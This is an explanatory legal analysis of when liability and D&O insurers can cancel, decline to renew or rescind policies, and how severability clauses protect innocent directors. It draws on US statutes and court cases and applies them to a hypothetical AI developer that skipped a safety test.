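The restrictions date from a shortage of liability insurance in the mid-1980s. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Liability Insurance Crisis*, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that insurance costs had risen by 100 to 500 percent for 40 percent of its members, and that insurers had cancelled the policies of about 20 percent. A legislative committee in Maine found in *Property Casualty and Liability Insurance* (1986) that some insurers had lost their reinsurance and were cancelling policies or raising rates mid-term, often with no more than a day's notice. At least twelve states had already limited cancellations in response.

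In July 1985, California's insurance commissioner asked insurers to voluntarily stop cancelling policies midterm. In March 1986, the mayor of Los Angeles complained that public agencies were still losing their cover, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bradley Asks Action to Prevent Midterm Insurance Cancellations* (1986). New York and New Hampshire passed their laws that year, and California's laws apply to commercial policies that took effect from January 1987.

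Insurers blamed the shortage on falling interest rates and unpredictable court awards, while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader accused them of manufacturing a crisis to win higher premiums. Whatever the cause, a business that loses its cover in June has to find a replacement quickly, and other insurers may be cutting back at the same time.

### New York's rules

Section 3426 of New York's Insurance Law, *Commercial lines insurance; cancellation and renewal provisions* (2022), lets an insurer cancel a new policy for any lawful reason during the first 60 days, normally on 20 days' notice. The state's Insurance Department called this a "free look". It explained that businesses often need cover within days or hours, and that insurers would be slower to provide it if they couldn't check the application afterwards. In the worked example, the policy starts on 1 January, so the insurer has until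 1 March to ask for the October test log. The free look doesn't apply to renewals.

After 60 days, the insurer needs one of the grounds in the statute and must give at least 15 days' written notice. It can cancel if the developer doesn't pay the premium, or if it discovers fraud or a material misrepresentation in the application. It can also cancel over an act, an omission or a breach of a policy condition that "substantially and materially increases the hazard insured against", but only if this happened during the current policy period. A similar ground covers a material change in the risk that makes it substantially greater than the one contemplated when the policy began. (The other grounds include criminal convictions, suspected arson and threats to the insurer's solvency.)

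The Insurance Department has said that "substantially and materially" means there must be a major change in the scale of the risk. A developer probably hasn't made such a change if it rewrites its framework but keeps testing every model, though it may have if it stops testing for dangerous capabilities just before releasing a much more capable model. The changed-risk ground doesn't mention any act by the policyholder, so an insurer could arguably use it when a new model turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone expected, even if the developer has kept all its safeguards.

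The October omission happened before the policy began, so the insurer can't treat it as an increase in hazard. The developer's false statement about testing is a misrepresentation, though, and the insurer can cancel on that ground when it discovers the truth. The statute, as published on FindLaw, doesn't limit the insurer's right to rescind instead. But cancelling first could weaken the case for rescission, because an insurer that cancels from July arguably treats the policy as valid until then.

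New York also restricts price increases during the policy. The insurer can charge more instead of cancelling if the hazard or the risk has increased enough to justify cancellation, but not because it has discovered a misrepresentation. So an insurer that learns in June what happened in October can't bill the developer for the missing $2 million. The same rule would probably limit a notice clause that let the insurer raise the premium after a change in safety practices. The insurer could insist on another $600,000 only if the change increased the hazard or the risk enough to justify cancellation.

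### A cancellation notice that failed

The notice must state the insurer's ground for cancelling and cite the relevant paragraph of the statute. In *Joseph v. Calvert Insurance Company* (1999), an insurer inspected a property in Queens seven weeks after the policy began and recommended removing flammable materials and junk. It gave the owner 30 days to comply. In December 1993 it sent a notice cancelling the policy from 10 January, giving as its reason "underwriting judgment, noncompliance of recommendations". The property burned the following July.

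The judge ruled for the owner because the notice did not cite the statute, even though he thought the insurer was clearly referring to an omission that increased the hazard. An insurer that cancels an AI developer's policy over "safety concerns" could make the same mistake, and might discover only after a large loss that the policy was still in force.

### Can an insurer cancel because the developer ignored its advice?

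Suppose an insurer recommends in March that the developer extend its red teaming from two days to two weeks, and the developer refuses. In 2009, New York's Insurance Department decided that ignoring a recommendation is not enough by itself to justify cancellation (*New York State Insurance Department Office of General Counsel Opinions*, 2009, reprinted on a legal blog). The Department reasoned that when an insurer inspects a risk and renews the policy anyway, a policyholder that changes nothing has not increased the hazard.

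Big I New York, an association of insurance agents, describes slightly broader grounds for cancelling in *Commercial Lines Policy Mid-Term Cancellation*. It says an insurer can cancel if it inspects after the policy starts, finds conditions that make the risk uninsurable, and recommends a remedy that the policyholder ignores. But it says the insurer must wait for renewal if the conditions existed before the policy began. Most conditions that an inspector finds in the first few months probably existed before the policy began.

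For an AI developer, it therefore matters when the weakness began. If red teaming already lasted only two days in January, the developer's refusal to extend it doesn't increase the hazard. If the developer cut it from two weeks to two days in May, and the cut was serious enough, the insurer can rely on the cut and doesn't need to rely on the refusal to reverse it.

Some laws do let insurers cancel when a policyholder ignores their advice. California lets workers' compensation insurers cancel if an employer materially fails to comply with their written safety recommendations, unless the employer fixes the problem within the notice period. Maine lets home insurers cancel if the owner hasn't followed reasonable recommendations within 90 days. But the insurer needs good records. In *Mark and Stephanie McLean v. American Modern Property and Casualty Insurance Company* (2026), Maine's insurance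 regulator ruled for the homeowners because the insurer couldn't prove that it communicated its recommendations.

### California and New Hampshire

California gives insurers a clearer way to enforce safety requirements. Section 676.2 of its Insurance Code lets an insurer cancel if the policyholder fails to carry out reasonable loss-control requirements that it agreed to as a condition of getting the policy or a particular rate. The failure must also materially increase a risk that the policy covers. If the developer had agreed to test every release in return for its $3 million premium, skipping a test in May could justify cancellation. In the worked example it made no such agreement, so the insurer would need another ground.

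An insurer may be able to cancel early if a change in the developer's activities adds to the risk or materially increases it. This ground doesn't apply if the policy already includes the added risk, and a developer could argue that a policy covering "all models" includes a more capable one. An insurer may also be able to cancel if the developer violates state laws "establishing safety standards" and the violation materially increases a risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so an insurer could try to cancel over a breach of the framework. The developer could answer that SB 53 doesn't establish a standard because it lets each company write its own rules. No court seems to have decided this. Arguing breach wouldn't help the insurer if the developer properly revised its framework before changing its practice.

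A Californian insurer can also raise the rate, cut the limit or change the conditions mid-term on several of these grounds, with 30 days' notice. Such a change may suit both sides better than cancellation.

New Hampshire's chapter 417-C, *Cancellation or Refusal to Renew Commercial Insurance*, is much more favourable to insurers in one respect. It lets them cancel for a violation of any policy term, even if the violation did not increase the risk. A developer that sent a required safety report a week late could lose its cover on 60 days' notice.

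| | New York | California | New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period before the insurer needs a listed ground | First 60 days of a new policy | First 60 days of a new policy | First 60 days of a new policy |
| Material misrepresentation in the application | 15 days' notice | 30 days' notice, or 10 for fraud | 60 days' notice |
| Broken safety requirement | Only if it substantially and materially increases the hazard; 15 days' notice | Only if the developer agreed to it for the policy or rate, it was reasonable, and the failure materially increases a risk; 30 days' notice | Any breach of a policy term; 60 days' notice |
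| Increased risk | Must be substantial and material; 15 days' notice | Must be material and come from a change in the business; 30 days' notice | Must be substantial; 10 days' notice |
| Notice of non-renewal | 60 to 120 days, or 30 to 120 for very large businesses | 60 to 120 days | At least 60 days |
| Increase at renewal that needs the same notice | More than 10 percent in the premium | More than 25 percent in the rate | More than 25 percent in the premium |

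### Policies outside these limits

The most important exception is for surplus lines insurance, which businesses buy from insurers not licensed in their state. New York's statute excludes it. In *Non-Renewal Notice on a Commercial General Liability Insurance Policy*, Big I New York quotes a 2002 opinion from the state regulator that only the policy's own terms govern cancellation and non-renewal. California also excludes surplus lines from its rules for commercial policies, but the Surplus Line Association of California notes that the insurer still has to follow the policy.

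The association describes surplus lines cover as typically "distressed, complex, unique, or high-capacity", which fits a $50 million policy for an AI developer. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, who back Armilla's AI policies, can sell surplus lines cover in California. The developer's policy that deals most directly with AI may therefore be the easiest for the insurer to cancel.

Policies outside the statutes often have a notice period, but it can be short. Hiscox London Market's *US Household clauses* (2020), a collection of wordings for American homes, includes a cancellation clause with 10 or 30 days' notice, depending on the state. Some states also regulate surplus lines directly. A *Louisiana Amendatory Endorsement* for policies from unlicensed insurers requires at least 30 days' notice for some kinds of cancellation.

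Large businesses aren't exempt from New York's limits on cancellation just because of their size. The state has a "Free Trade Zone" in which insurers can sell some large or unusual policies with less regulation of rates and wording. Big I New York's example of ignored recommendations involved a policy from this zone, and the association still applied section 3426. The New York State Senate's bill *S5811* (2011) proposed exempting policies for large commercial buyers from certain approvals of rates and forms, which are separate from cancellation.

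A developer's size does reduce the notice its insurer must give at renewal. New York requires only 30 days' notice for a "jumbo risk", meaning a business with annual revenue above $100 million that pays at least $500,000 for the policy. Any leading AI developer would qualify. For some layers of cover that sit above at least $10 million of underlying insurance, the insurer must give notice if it won't renew, but not if it will renew on worse terms. A developer with several layers could get months of warning from its first insurer and almost none from the insurers above it.

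### Why D&O insurers usually can't cancel

D&O policies commonly let the insurer cancel only if the company doesn't pay its premium. A sample clause in PropertyCasualty360's *Cancellation and Termination of Coverage* (2017) allows the insurer to cancel "solely for reason of non-payment of premium", while the company can cancel at any time. Chubb's *CODA Premier Directors and Officers Liability Excess DIC Policy* has the same restriction. New York's statute permits such terms because they are more generous to the policyholder than the law requires.

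The reason is that shareholders often take months to sue after bad news. If the insurer could cancel when a newspaper revealed that an AI developer had skipped its safety tests, the managers would lose their cover just before they needed it, and capable people would be less willing to serve as directors. An insurer that has sold such a policy can't cancel in May, however alarming the new framework is, and has to wait for renewal unless it has a case for rescission.

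### What changes at renewal

At renewal, the insurer no longer needs to prove that the risk has increased. It can ask new questions, require an outside laboratory to test the developer's models, raise the price, add an AI exclusion, lower the coverage limit or decline to renew. Under English law, the developer's duty to disclose also applies again, and an American developer must answer any new questions truthfully.

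Renewal may also be when the insurer first hears about a change. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), a study based on interviews with people in the industry, found that insurers normally learned how a client had changed when its policy came up for renewal.

New York requires the insurer to give its reasons if it won't renew, or if it will renew only with a lower limit, a higher deductible, a new exclusion or a premium more than 10 percent higher. Under California's similar rule, printed in Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020), if the insurer gives notice late, the old policy continues on the same terms until 60 days after the notice.

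In New York, if the insurer's notice arrives late but before the policy expires, cover generally continues for 60 days after the notice. If it arrives on or after the expiry date, the policyholder gets another full policy period on the old terms, at the lower of the old and new rates.

Insurers often get renewal notices wrong, according to Big I New York's *Insurers, Get Your Act Together on Commercial Lines Renewals* (2022). The association hears complaints at least once a week. One insurer raised a flood deductible from $25,000 to $250,000 without warning, and another thought it could avoid giving notice of a 17 percent increase by moving the policy to another company in its group. Insurers now adding AI exclusions to thousands of policies could easily make similar mistakes. A developer that finds a new exclusion in its renewal documents should check when the insurer first mentioned it.

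### Why renewal matters more for claims-made policies

A developer that loses the renewal of a claims-made policy can also lose cover for work it has already done. Suppose the developer releases a model in June, the model gives customers faulty advice for several months, and they sue the following February. The first year's policy doesn't cover the claim because it expired in December. A second-year policy covers it only if it includes claims about conduct before January. The insurer could renew but set a "retroactive date" of 1 January, which removes earlier conduct from the cover, or it could exclude claims about the June model by name.

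Many businesses have an occurrence policy for bodily injury and property damage. It covers injury or damage that happens during the policy period, even if the claim arrives years later, so non-renewal affects only future harm. With a claims-made policy, by contrast, the insurer's decision in January can affect coverage for every model the developer has released, which gives the insurer much more influence than it had in May.

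One way a developer can protect itself is to report problems before they lead to claims. Many claims-made policies let the policyholder report circumstances that may lead to a claim, and then treat any resulting claim as if it had been made in that policy year. If the developer learns in November that the June model has been giving dangerous advice, it should report this before the policy expires. The report needs details such as what went wrong, when it happened and who might sue. A general warning that "our models may cause harm" probably wouldn't be enough. The insurer will read the report before deciding whether to renew, but the developer may have to disclose the same facts on the renewal application anyway.

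The other protection is an extended reporting period, or "tail", which lets the policyholder report claims that arise after the policy ends, if they concern earlier conduct. Tails are common when a company changes owners. Skadden's *Insurance Considerations for Directors and Officers of Delaware Entities* (2021) says they typically last six years for D&O insurance, cost a multiple of the annual premium and can't be cancelled. According to the law firm Hunton, many D&O policies also provide a tail when they end for other reasons, if the company pays extra or meets other conditions. At twice the premium in the worked example, a tail would cost the developer $6 million. The developer would still need a new policy for models released after the old one ended.

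### From May to January

The table gives a timeline of the worked example under two policies, one governed by New York's statute and the other a surplus lines policy that lets the insurer cancel for any reason on 30 days' notice and doesn't mention renewal. It assumes that the developer has its headquarters in New York, qualifies as a jumbo risk and first bought the policy on 1 January.

| Date | Policy under New York's statute | Surplus lines policy |
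|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 1 March | The insurer can cancel for any lawful reason on 20 days' notice | The insurer can cancel for any reason on 30 days' notice |
| 20 May: the insurer learns that the developer has weakened its framework | It can cancel from 4 June, or charge more, but only if the hazard has substantially and materially increased | It can cancel from 19 June without giving a reason |
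| 20 August: the $80 million claim arrives | Cancelling now would not affect the claim | Cancelling now would not affect the claim |
| 10 September: the insurer discovers the October omission | It can cancel from 25 September for misrepresentation, or seek rescission | It can cancel from 10 October, or seek rescission |
| 2 September to 1 December | It can give notice that it won't renew, or will renew on worse terms | It need not give notice |
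| 31 December | The policy expires if the insurer gave proper notice | The policy expires |

If the surplus lines insurer sends its cancellation notice on 20 May, the policy won't cover the August claim, which could cost the developer $50 million. The insurer doesn't have to show that the new framework made the models more dangerous. Under New York's statute, it would have to prove this if the developer challenged the cancellation, and if it failed, the policy would still cover the August claim.

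Under the statute, an insurer that gives late notice of non-renewal must also extend cover. If it sends notice on 20 December, cover continues until 18 February. The statute increases the policy's annual limit only in proportion to the extra time, so 49 more days would add about $6.7 million to a $50 million annual limit. If the August claim had already used up the limit, the developer would have only that $6.7 million for new claims until 18 February. If the insurer waited until 5 January to send notice, it would have to provide another full year of cover.

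A developer buying surplus lines coverage can avoid the worst of these results by negotiating beforehand. It could ask the insurer to agree to cancel only for non-payment, as D&O insurers do, or to write New York's grounds for cancellation into the contract. It could also ask for 90 days' notice of non-renewal and a tail at a fixed price. An insurer that agreed to all this would want to charge more or investigate more thoroughly in December.

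### How cyber insurers used renewal

Cyber insurance shows how much insurers can demand at renewal when cover is scarce. Ransomware attacks increased sharply around 2020. Insurers' losses and legal defence costs on standalone cyber policies rose to 73 percent of premiums in 2020, from an average of 42 percent over the previous five years (Workplace Privacy Report, *Does Your Cyber Insurance Policy Look More Like Health Insurance*, 2022). Mott, Turner and colleagues drew on interviews and workshops with 96 professionals and identified ransomware as a key reason that cover became more expensive and harder to get (*Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, 2023).

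Total American cyber insurance premiums rose by 74 percent in 2021, to $4.83 billion, according to S&P Global. Some of the increase came from new customers, but one executive told S&P that rates in 2022 averaged more than double those of 2021. Insurers also cut coverage limits for riskier sectors such as health care and education, as CyberScoop reports in *Cyber insurance premiums rise as ransomware, hacks continue, GAO finds*.

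Nearly all cyber insurers also began requiring multi-factor authentication in 2021, according to the wholesale broker RPS in *Cyber Liability Underwriting a Work in Progress*. Gallagher (2022) reported in *Cybersecurity Controls are Driving Insurance Renewal Terms and Pricing* that underwriters offered businesses without multi-factor authentication limits of only $100,000 to $250,000 or refused to cover ransomware at all. An insurance trade group spokesperson said that organisations which left known weaknesses unfixed would probably face a higher premium or non-renewal, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Insurance Price Hike Hits Local Governments Hard* (2022).

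It is less clear how much the new requirements reduced losses. Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios (claims and defence costs as a share of premiums) across the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The gap between the best and worst quarters of these groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. The researchers attribute this partly to careful selection of customers and mandatory security controls. But they sort the insurers by the same loss ratios they are trying to explain, so some of the gap must be due to luck. They also acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security.

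Competition then returned. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that cyber insurance has been profitable overall, and profits attract new insurers. By the second quarter of 2025, prices had fallen for eleven quarters in a row, according to Aon figures in Davis's *Cyber insurance pricing softens*. Risk had not fallen with prices, and in February 2026 the broker Lockton described "a rare divergence between underlying risk and insurance pricing", Insurance Times reported. By early 2026, American prices had nearly stopped falling but European prices were still going down, according to Dyson (2026).

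Some insurers relaxed their requirements as well as lowering their prices. Ian Summerfield of Pen Underwriting says in Insurance Post's *Cyber competition must not weaken underwriting discipline* that parts of the market no longer insist on multi-factor authentication. Scott Davies, an underwriter at Dual UK, says in the same publication's *Soft cyber market eroding underwriting discipline* that underwriters avoid questioning clients too closely for fear of losing the business. However, an industry source in Insurance Business' *Why this soft market could be the most dangerous yet for cyber* doesn't think security controls are getting weaker, but worries that they aren't keeping up with attackers who use AI. These are the impressions of people who sell insurance, and none of them says how many insurers have dropped a requirement.

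The clearest evidence of lighter checks concerns small policies. Cyber insurers would provide up to $3 million of cover with limited underwriting to businesses in most sectors, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber market softens, but risks mount as coverage gaps persist*. An insurer risking $50 million on one AI developer has much more reason to keep asking for test logs, even if a competitor offers a lower price. But if several insurers wanted the same developer's business, the developer could choose the one that asked for the least information.

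## Do innocent directors lose their cover when someone else misled the insurer?

In much of the United States, one executive's false statement can let the insurer rescind a D&O policy against everyone it covers, including directors who knew nothing about the statement. The company and the insurer can agree otherwise by adding a severability clause, which stops one person's knowledge or false statement from counting against another. These clauses vary a lot, so whether an outside director is still insured after the chief executive lies to the insurer about AI testing can depend on a few words.

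### What each part of a D&O policy pays for

D&O policies originally covered only individual directors and officers, according to the law firm K&L Gates. Insurers later added cover for the company, and a policy now usually has three parts. *In Re HealthSouth Corp. Ins. Litigation* (2004), an Alabama federal court decision, reproduces typical wording from a policy for HealthSouth, a large physical therapy provider.

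Side A pays a director's or officer's losses when the company doesn't, which matters most when the company is bankrupt. Side B reimburses the company when it does pay those losses (lawyers call this indemnifying the director or officer). Side C pays claims against the company itself. In HealthSouth's policy, as in many policies for listed companies, Side C covered only claims about the company's securities, such as a shareholder lawsuit alleging that false statements had inflated the share price.

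All three parts usually depend on a single application. One officer signs it for the company and every director, and most directors may never see it. If an answer is false, the insurer can argue that, had it known the truth, it would not have covered any of them on the same terms.

### The rule without a severability clause

Under section 650 of California's Insurance Code, rescission applies to everyone a policy covers "unless the contract provides otherwise". New York's courts, without such a statute, have also let insurers rescind against directors who didn't know that the application was false. They reason that the insurer agreed to one contract based on one application, so the contract can't be valid for only some of the people it covers.

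*Let's Call the Whole Thing Off* (Borja, Cooper and colleagues, 2018), written by insurance lawyers and a broker, describes exceptions that some courts have found. In a 2016 case, a man practised medicine at a nursing home under a stolen identity. A federal appeals court refused to let the insurer rescind cover for everyone else on the policy, partly because they didn't know about the fraud and partly because no term in the policy expressly took their cover away.

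In another 2016 case, a bank's vice president embezzled nearly $2 million and then signed an insurance application stating that the bank knew of nothing likely to lead to a claim. A federal court in Louisiana held that the vice president's knowledge did not count as the bank's, because he was lying to protect himself at the bank's expense. This exception would probably be of little use to an AI developer, because a chief executive who hides a skipped safety test is usually trying to help the company launch a model sooner or pay a lower premium.

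English law probably starts from a position similar to California's. The company makes the contract and presents the risk, while the directors usually benefit from the policy without being parties to it. If the company's breach lets the insurer avoid the policy, the directors have no policy to claim under. If the breach was innocent and the insurer only has to pay 60 percent of a claim, as in the worked example, the reduction would presumably apply to the directors' claims too. A clause that only forbids rescission might not prevent that, so a director of an English company should ask for one that also rules out reduced payments.

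### How one signature ended everyone's cover at Homestore

Homestore ran websites that listed homes for sale. In August 2001 its chief financial officer, Joseph Shew, signed an application to renew its D&O insurance. The insurer, Genesis, also required the company's latest quarterly report to investors, which showed revenue of $105.5 million. Genesis issued a policy with a $10 million limit. TIG, which received the same application and read the same report, provided another $5 million of coverage above that limit.

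In December, Homestore announced an inquiry into its accounts. It later lowered its reported revenue for that quarter to $63.8 million, and shareholders sued the company and many of its directors and officers. Shew pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit securities fraud and admitted that when he signed the application, he knew the report was false. TIG asked a California court to let it rescind the policy for everyone insured under it.

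The policy did distinguish between people who knew the truth and people who didn't. A director who hadn't signed the application but knew it was false would lose cover. If someone who had signed it knew it was false, the policy "in its entirety shall be void". The directors argued that this second provision took cover away only from the signers.

In *TIG Ins. Co. of Michigan v. Homestore, Inc* (2006), the Court of Appeal rejected the directors' argument. Justice Perluss reasoned that their reading would make the distinction between signers and non-signers pointless, because anyone who knew of the misstatement would lose cover and anyone who didn't would keep it. He also saw nothing unfair in holding the directors to the contract, since a company of Homestore's size could have bought a policy with a severability clause. A federal appeals court had already let Genesis rescind its own policy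 against everyone.

The clause tested what the signer knew on the day the policy began, including anything learned after signing. Suppose an AI developer's finance chief signs the application in November, honestly believing that every release passed its tests, and hears about the October omission on 20 December. If the policy starts on 1 January and the finance chief hasn't corrected the application, a clause like Homestore's would let the insurer rescind against the whole board.

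### Why an "innocent insureds" clause may not help

Many policies protect innocent people from exclusions but not from rescission. PropertyCasualty360's *Understanding D&O Severability Provisions* (2004) calls protection from exclusions "severability of conduct" and protection from rescission "severability of the application". D&O policies exclude fraud, but with severability of conduct, the chief executive's fraud doesn't trigger that exclusion for an outside director. With severability of the application, the insurer can't rescind the outside director's cover because the chief executive lied to it.

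An accounting firm with two managing partners, Laurence Brown and Ronald Mangini, had only the first kind of protection. Brown signed the firm's application for liability insurance and answered "no" when asked whether anyone there gave investment advice or promoted investments. According to the insurer, Brown had been selling clients fictitious stock and promissory notes, a scheme that took in more than $2 million. The policy promised to keep covering anyone who had not taken part in dishonest acts "or in the concealment thereof from us". A client who had taken over Mangini's rights argued that concealment "from us" must include lies on the application.

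In *Continental Casualty Company v. Marshall Granger & Company* (2013), a federal judge in New York disagreed. The clause began "If coverage under this Policy would be excluded", so Judge Seibel read it as an exception to the dishonesty exclusion that applied only if a valid policy existed. The insurer wanted to rescind the whole policy and wasn't relying on that exclusion. The firm could have bargained for a severability clause that covered the application, but hadn't.

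The decision is a weak test of how courts treat blameless people. At that early stage, the judge had to assume that the insurer's allegations were true, including that Mangini had known about the scheme and signed some of the false certificates. Partnership law also helped bind Mangini to Brown's answers, and it wouldn't apply to a company director. But the court later confirmed that the insurer could rescind against everyone, "innocent" or not, unless it had given up the right, according to the insurer's lawyers in *Wiley Rein Secures Favorable Outcome for Insurer in Jury Trial*. The insurer eventually won, according to Business Insurance's *CNA can rescind professional liability policy after fraud conviction*.

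A court in Georgia was harsher in 2016. A lawyer had stolen more than $1 million from clients without his partner's knowledge, then signed an insurance application stating that he knew of nothing that might lead to a claim. The partner relied on the policy's innocent-insured clause, but the court held that rescission voided the whole policy, including that clause (*Rescission Voids All Policy Provisions, Including Innocent Insured Provision*).

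Severability of conduct can make a director's position worse. Homestore's policy stated that one person's conduct would not count against another under the exclusions for fraud and crime. The directors took this to mean that the whole policy treated them separately. The court concluded the opposite because TIG, the insurer, knew how to protect innocent people when it meant to and had not done so in the clause about the application.

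Courts also disagree about whether a severability clause protects innocent insureds when a policy excludes harm caused by the intentional acts of "an" or "any" insured. Read literally, such an exclusion removes everyone's cover for harm that one insured caused intentionally. The California Supreme Court noted this split in 2010 and decided that the clause did preserve cover for a mother whose son had allegedly abused a child in her home.

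### The range of severability clauses

The weakest common clause protects innocent people unless the person who signed the application knew the truth. ClearOne, a maker of conferencing equipment, had such a clause in its policy. According to a decision by the Tenth Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, the clause stopped one person's knowledge from counting against another, except knowledge "possessed by the person(s) executing the application".

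A company can end up with this clause while thinking it has bought something better. In 2000, Cutter & Buck, a sportswear company, shipped goods to three distributors and recorded the shipments as sales, although the distributors were only storing the goods until the company found buyers. When the goods came back, managers hid the returns in the accounts. The next year, the company's insurance broker asked the insurer, Genesis, to "Provide Severability to the Application". The broker suggested no wording, so the underwriter, Winnie Van, drafted a clause under which one director's knowledge would not count against the others, "except for material information known to the person or persons who signed the Application". The finance chief, Steve Lowber, then signed the application.

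Van first testified that innocent directors would keep their cover if the signer had lied. She later corrected herself and admitted that her clause matched the insurer's standard one on this point. She had not explained this to the broker, who she thought knew the insurer's policies well enough.

In *Cutter & Buck, Inc. v. Genesis Insurance* (2004), Judge Pechman held that the policy's wording was clear and that Genesis could rescind the policy for everyone, including the company. An appeals court upheld the decision (*Cutter & Buck Inc. v. Genesis Insurance*, 2005). The company had a severability clause, but it needed one without the exception for signers.

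A stronger clause protects each person's cover from what others said or knew, but it doesn't protect the company's cover. HealthSouth's policy treated the application as a separate one for each person, and provided that no statement or knowledge of one "shall be imputed to any other Insured Person". For the company's own cover (Side C), however, an added term counted the knowledge of any of these people as the company's.

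Other policies count only the knowledge of a few named officers, typically the chief executive and the finance chief. For some exclusions, HealthSouth's policy counted only what the finance chief, the president and the chairman knew. An insurer covering an AI developer might want to add the head of safety to the list, since a finance chief may know nothing about testing.

The HealthSouth litigation shows how much protection a clause like this can give. Ten insurers tried to get out of policies that gave HealthSouth up to $200 million of D&O cover for a single year. Eleven of the company's current and former officers and employees had pleaded guilty. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that HealthSouth's financial filings were false, that the insurers had relied on them, and that none would have issued its policy if it had known the truth, but she still held that the insurers could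 not rescind against everyone.

*Rescission Limited to Individuals Who Made Knowing Misstatements in the Application* (2004) describes a clause that let an insurer rescind coverage only against people who had themselves made a knowing misrepresentation in the written application. Alabama's statute would otherwise have allowed rescission for some innocent misstatements, so the clause protected people who had made honest mistakes as well as those who had made no statement.

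Full severability extends the protection to everyone on the policy, including the company. A separate policy for the managers of HealthSouth's retirement plan provided that no knowledge of "an Insured" would count against "any other Insured". It is unclear how much this helps a company, because a company knows things only through its people. If even the chief executive's knowledge never counted as the company's, the company could probably never be found to have knowingly misled the insurer.

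The strongest protection is Side A cover that the insurer promises not to rescind for any reason. Insurers often sell it as a separate policy above the ordinary D&O cover, and only individuals can claim on it. In *HealthSouth*, the court accepted that an insurer can give up its statutory grounds for rescission by contract. Because the promise can protect even the person who lied, insurers rely instead on the fraud exclusion, which commonly applies only after a court's final finding against that person. A judge might also refuse, on public policy grounds, to let a liar benefit from the promise.

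None of these clauses necessarily overrides a "prior knowledge" exclusion. Application forms often ask whether anyone knows of facts that might lead to a claim, and exclude any claim that arises from facts the applicant should have disclosed. Borja and colleagues warn that severability often applies only to rescission. An outside director could therefore keep the policy but have no cover for a lawsuit about a skipped safety test if the chief executive knew it had been skipped and didn't disclose it.

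### When public filings become part of the application

D&O insurers often treat a listed company's statements to investors as part of its application. Homestore had to submit its quarterly report. ClearOne's form asked for a list of executives, and the company answered "See 10K", meaning its annual report to the US securities regulator. The form incorporated everything the company had supplied in writing.

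Cutter & Buck didn't attach the required filings to its application. It sent some of them more than two months later, and Genesis downloaded the rest. Lowber had declared that "the statements herein" were true, and Cutter & Buck argued that this declaration covered only what he had written on the form. Pechman held that the declaration also covered the filings, because the form listed them as required application materials.

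Zurich, one of HealthSouth's insurers, went further in 2001 by adding a term under which it relied on the company's annual and quarterly reports, interim accounts and notices to shareholders, whether it received them directly or "from public sources".

All these disputes concerned financial figures, but the same wording would cover safety statements in the same documents. Suppose a listed AI developer writes in its annual report that every release passes a full dangerous-capability test. The sentence is written for investors, but if the D&O policy defines the application to include the report, the developer has also made a representation to its insurer. A registration statement such as Anthropic's S-1 could also be part of the application.

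The same would be true if the annual report said that the developer follows its safety framework, even if the framework is only on the developer's website.

A company can limit the risk by narrowing the policy's definition of the application. *HealthSouth* discusses a 1986 Californian case in which an insurer tried to rescind a D&O policy because of false public filings. The court refused because, under the policy's terms, the insurer had relied only on the statements in the application itself. A developer could ask for similar wording, or for a definition that covers financial statements but not descriptions of its safety practices. An insurer that bases its price on those practices would have good reason to refuse that definition.

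### One skipped test and three people

Suppose the developer in the worked example is a listed company and also buys D&O insurance. In its annual report, which forms part of the application, the company states that every release passes a full test. The chief executive knows that the test was skipped for one release in October and signs the application anyway. The head of safety has noticed a gap in the log and suspects the truth, but hasn't asked anyone about it. An outside director has read the annual report and knows nothing more.

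After the $80 million loss in August, the share price falls, and shareholders sue all three people and the company. The table shows who would probably keep their cover under each type of clause if American law applies, the insurer can prove everything else it needs for rescission, and no prior-knowledge exclusion applies.

| Protection in the policy | Chief executive | Head of safety | Outside director | Company |
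|---|---|---|---|---|
| No severability clause | Loses cover | Loses cover | Loses cover | Loses cover |
| The signer's knowledge counts against everyone | Loses cover | Loses cover | Loses cover | Loses cover |
| Individuals are separate, but the chief executive's knowledge counts against the company | Loses cover | Probably keeps cover | Keeps cover | Loses Side C |
| Full severability | Loses cover | Probably keeps cover | Keeps cover | Uncertain |
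| Side A cover that the insurer can't rescind | Keeps cover, subject to the fraud exclusion | Keeps cover | Keeps cover | Not covered by this policy |

Under the clause that separates individuals, the company may keep some of its cover. HealthSouth's policy counted officers' knowledge against the company only for Side C. With similar wording, the developer could still indemnify the outside director and recover the money under Side B. If the developer went bankrupt, the insurer would pay the director directly under Side A.

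The head of safety's position is the least certain. A suspicion is not the same as knowledge, and under HealthSouth the insurer would have to show that the head of safety personally made a statement they knew was false. But the result could change if the head of safety wrote the sentence about testing, knowing it was false. In a New York case about Tyco's former chief executive, which Seibel discusses, the insurer had to allege that he had participated "directly or indirectly" in misleading it, and supplying the false sentence might count as such participation.

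A prior-knowledge exclusion could also affect the head of safety. IRMI cites cases in which courts asked what the person actually knew, and then what a reasonable person with that knowledge would have expected. The head of safety knew about the gap in the log, but it is debatable whether a reasonable head of safety would have expected it to lead to a lawsuit.

Who keeps cover depends largely on who signs. If the finance chief had signed without knowing about October, a clause like Homestore's would remove cover for the chief executive but not for the other two. A clause like Cutter & Buck's would also protect those two, but the company could still lose its cover because that clause saved only individuals. Developers therefore have some reason to choose a signer who knows little about testing, and insurers have reason to insist on the chief executive or the head of safety. An insurer can also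 require the signer to declare that the answers are true "after reasonable inquiry", which makes it harder for a signer who asked nobody to plead ignorance.

### Who pays for lawyers during the dispute

A director sued by shareholders needs a lawyer at once, but a dispute about rescission can take years. Homestore's insurer sued in February 2003, and the California appeal ended in March 2006. If insurers could stop paying as soon as they announced a rescission, a director might run out of money before winning the dispute.

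A federal judge in Pennsylvania considered this problem after the collapse of Adelphia, a cable company whose founding family was accused of fraud. Its D&O insurers had declared the policies rescinded without waiting for a court. *Insurers Must Advance Defense Costs under Unilaterally Rescinded D&O Policy* (2004) reports that the judge ordered them to keep paying defence costs until a court decided whether they could rescind. "Insurance carriers do not function as courts of law," he wrote, according to the business publication CFO. He awarded $300,000 each to five former executives, including the founder, John Rigas, and three of his sons.

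The decision didn't depend on a severability clause. It protected the accused executives as much as it would have protected innocent ones, but only temporarily. The judge noted that the policy did not let the insurers decide on their own to refuse payment, so an insurer could try to add that right to its next policy.

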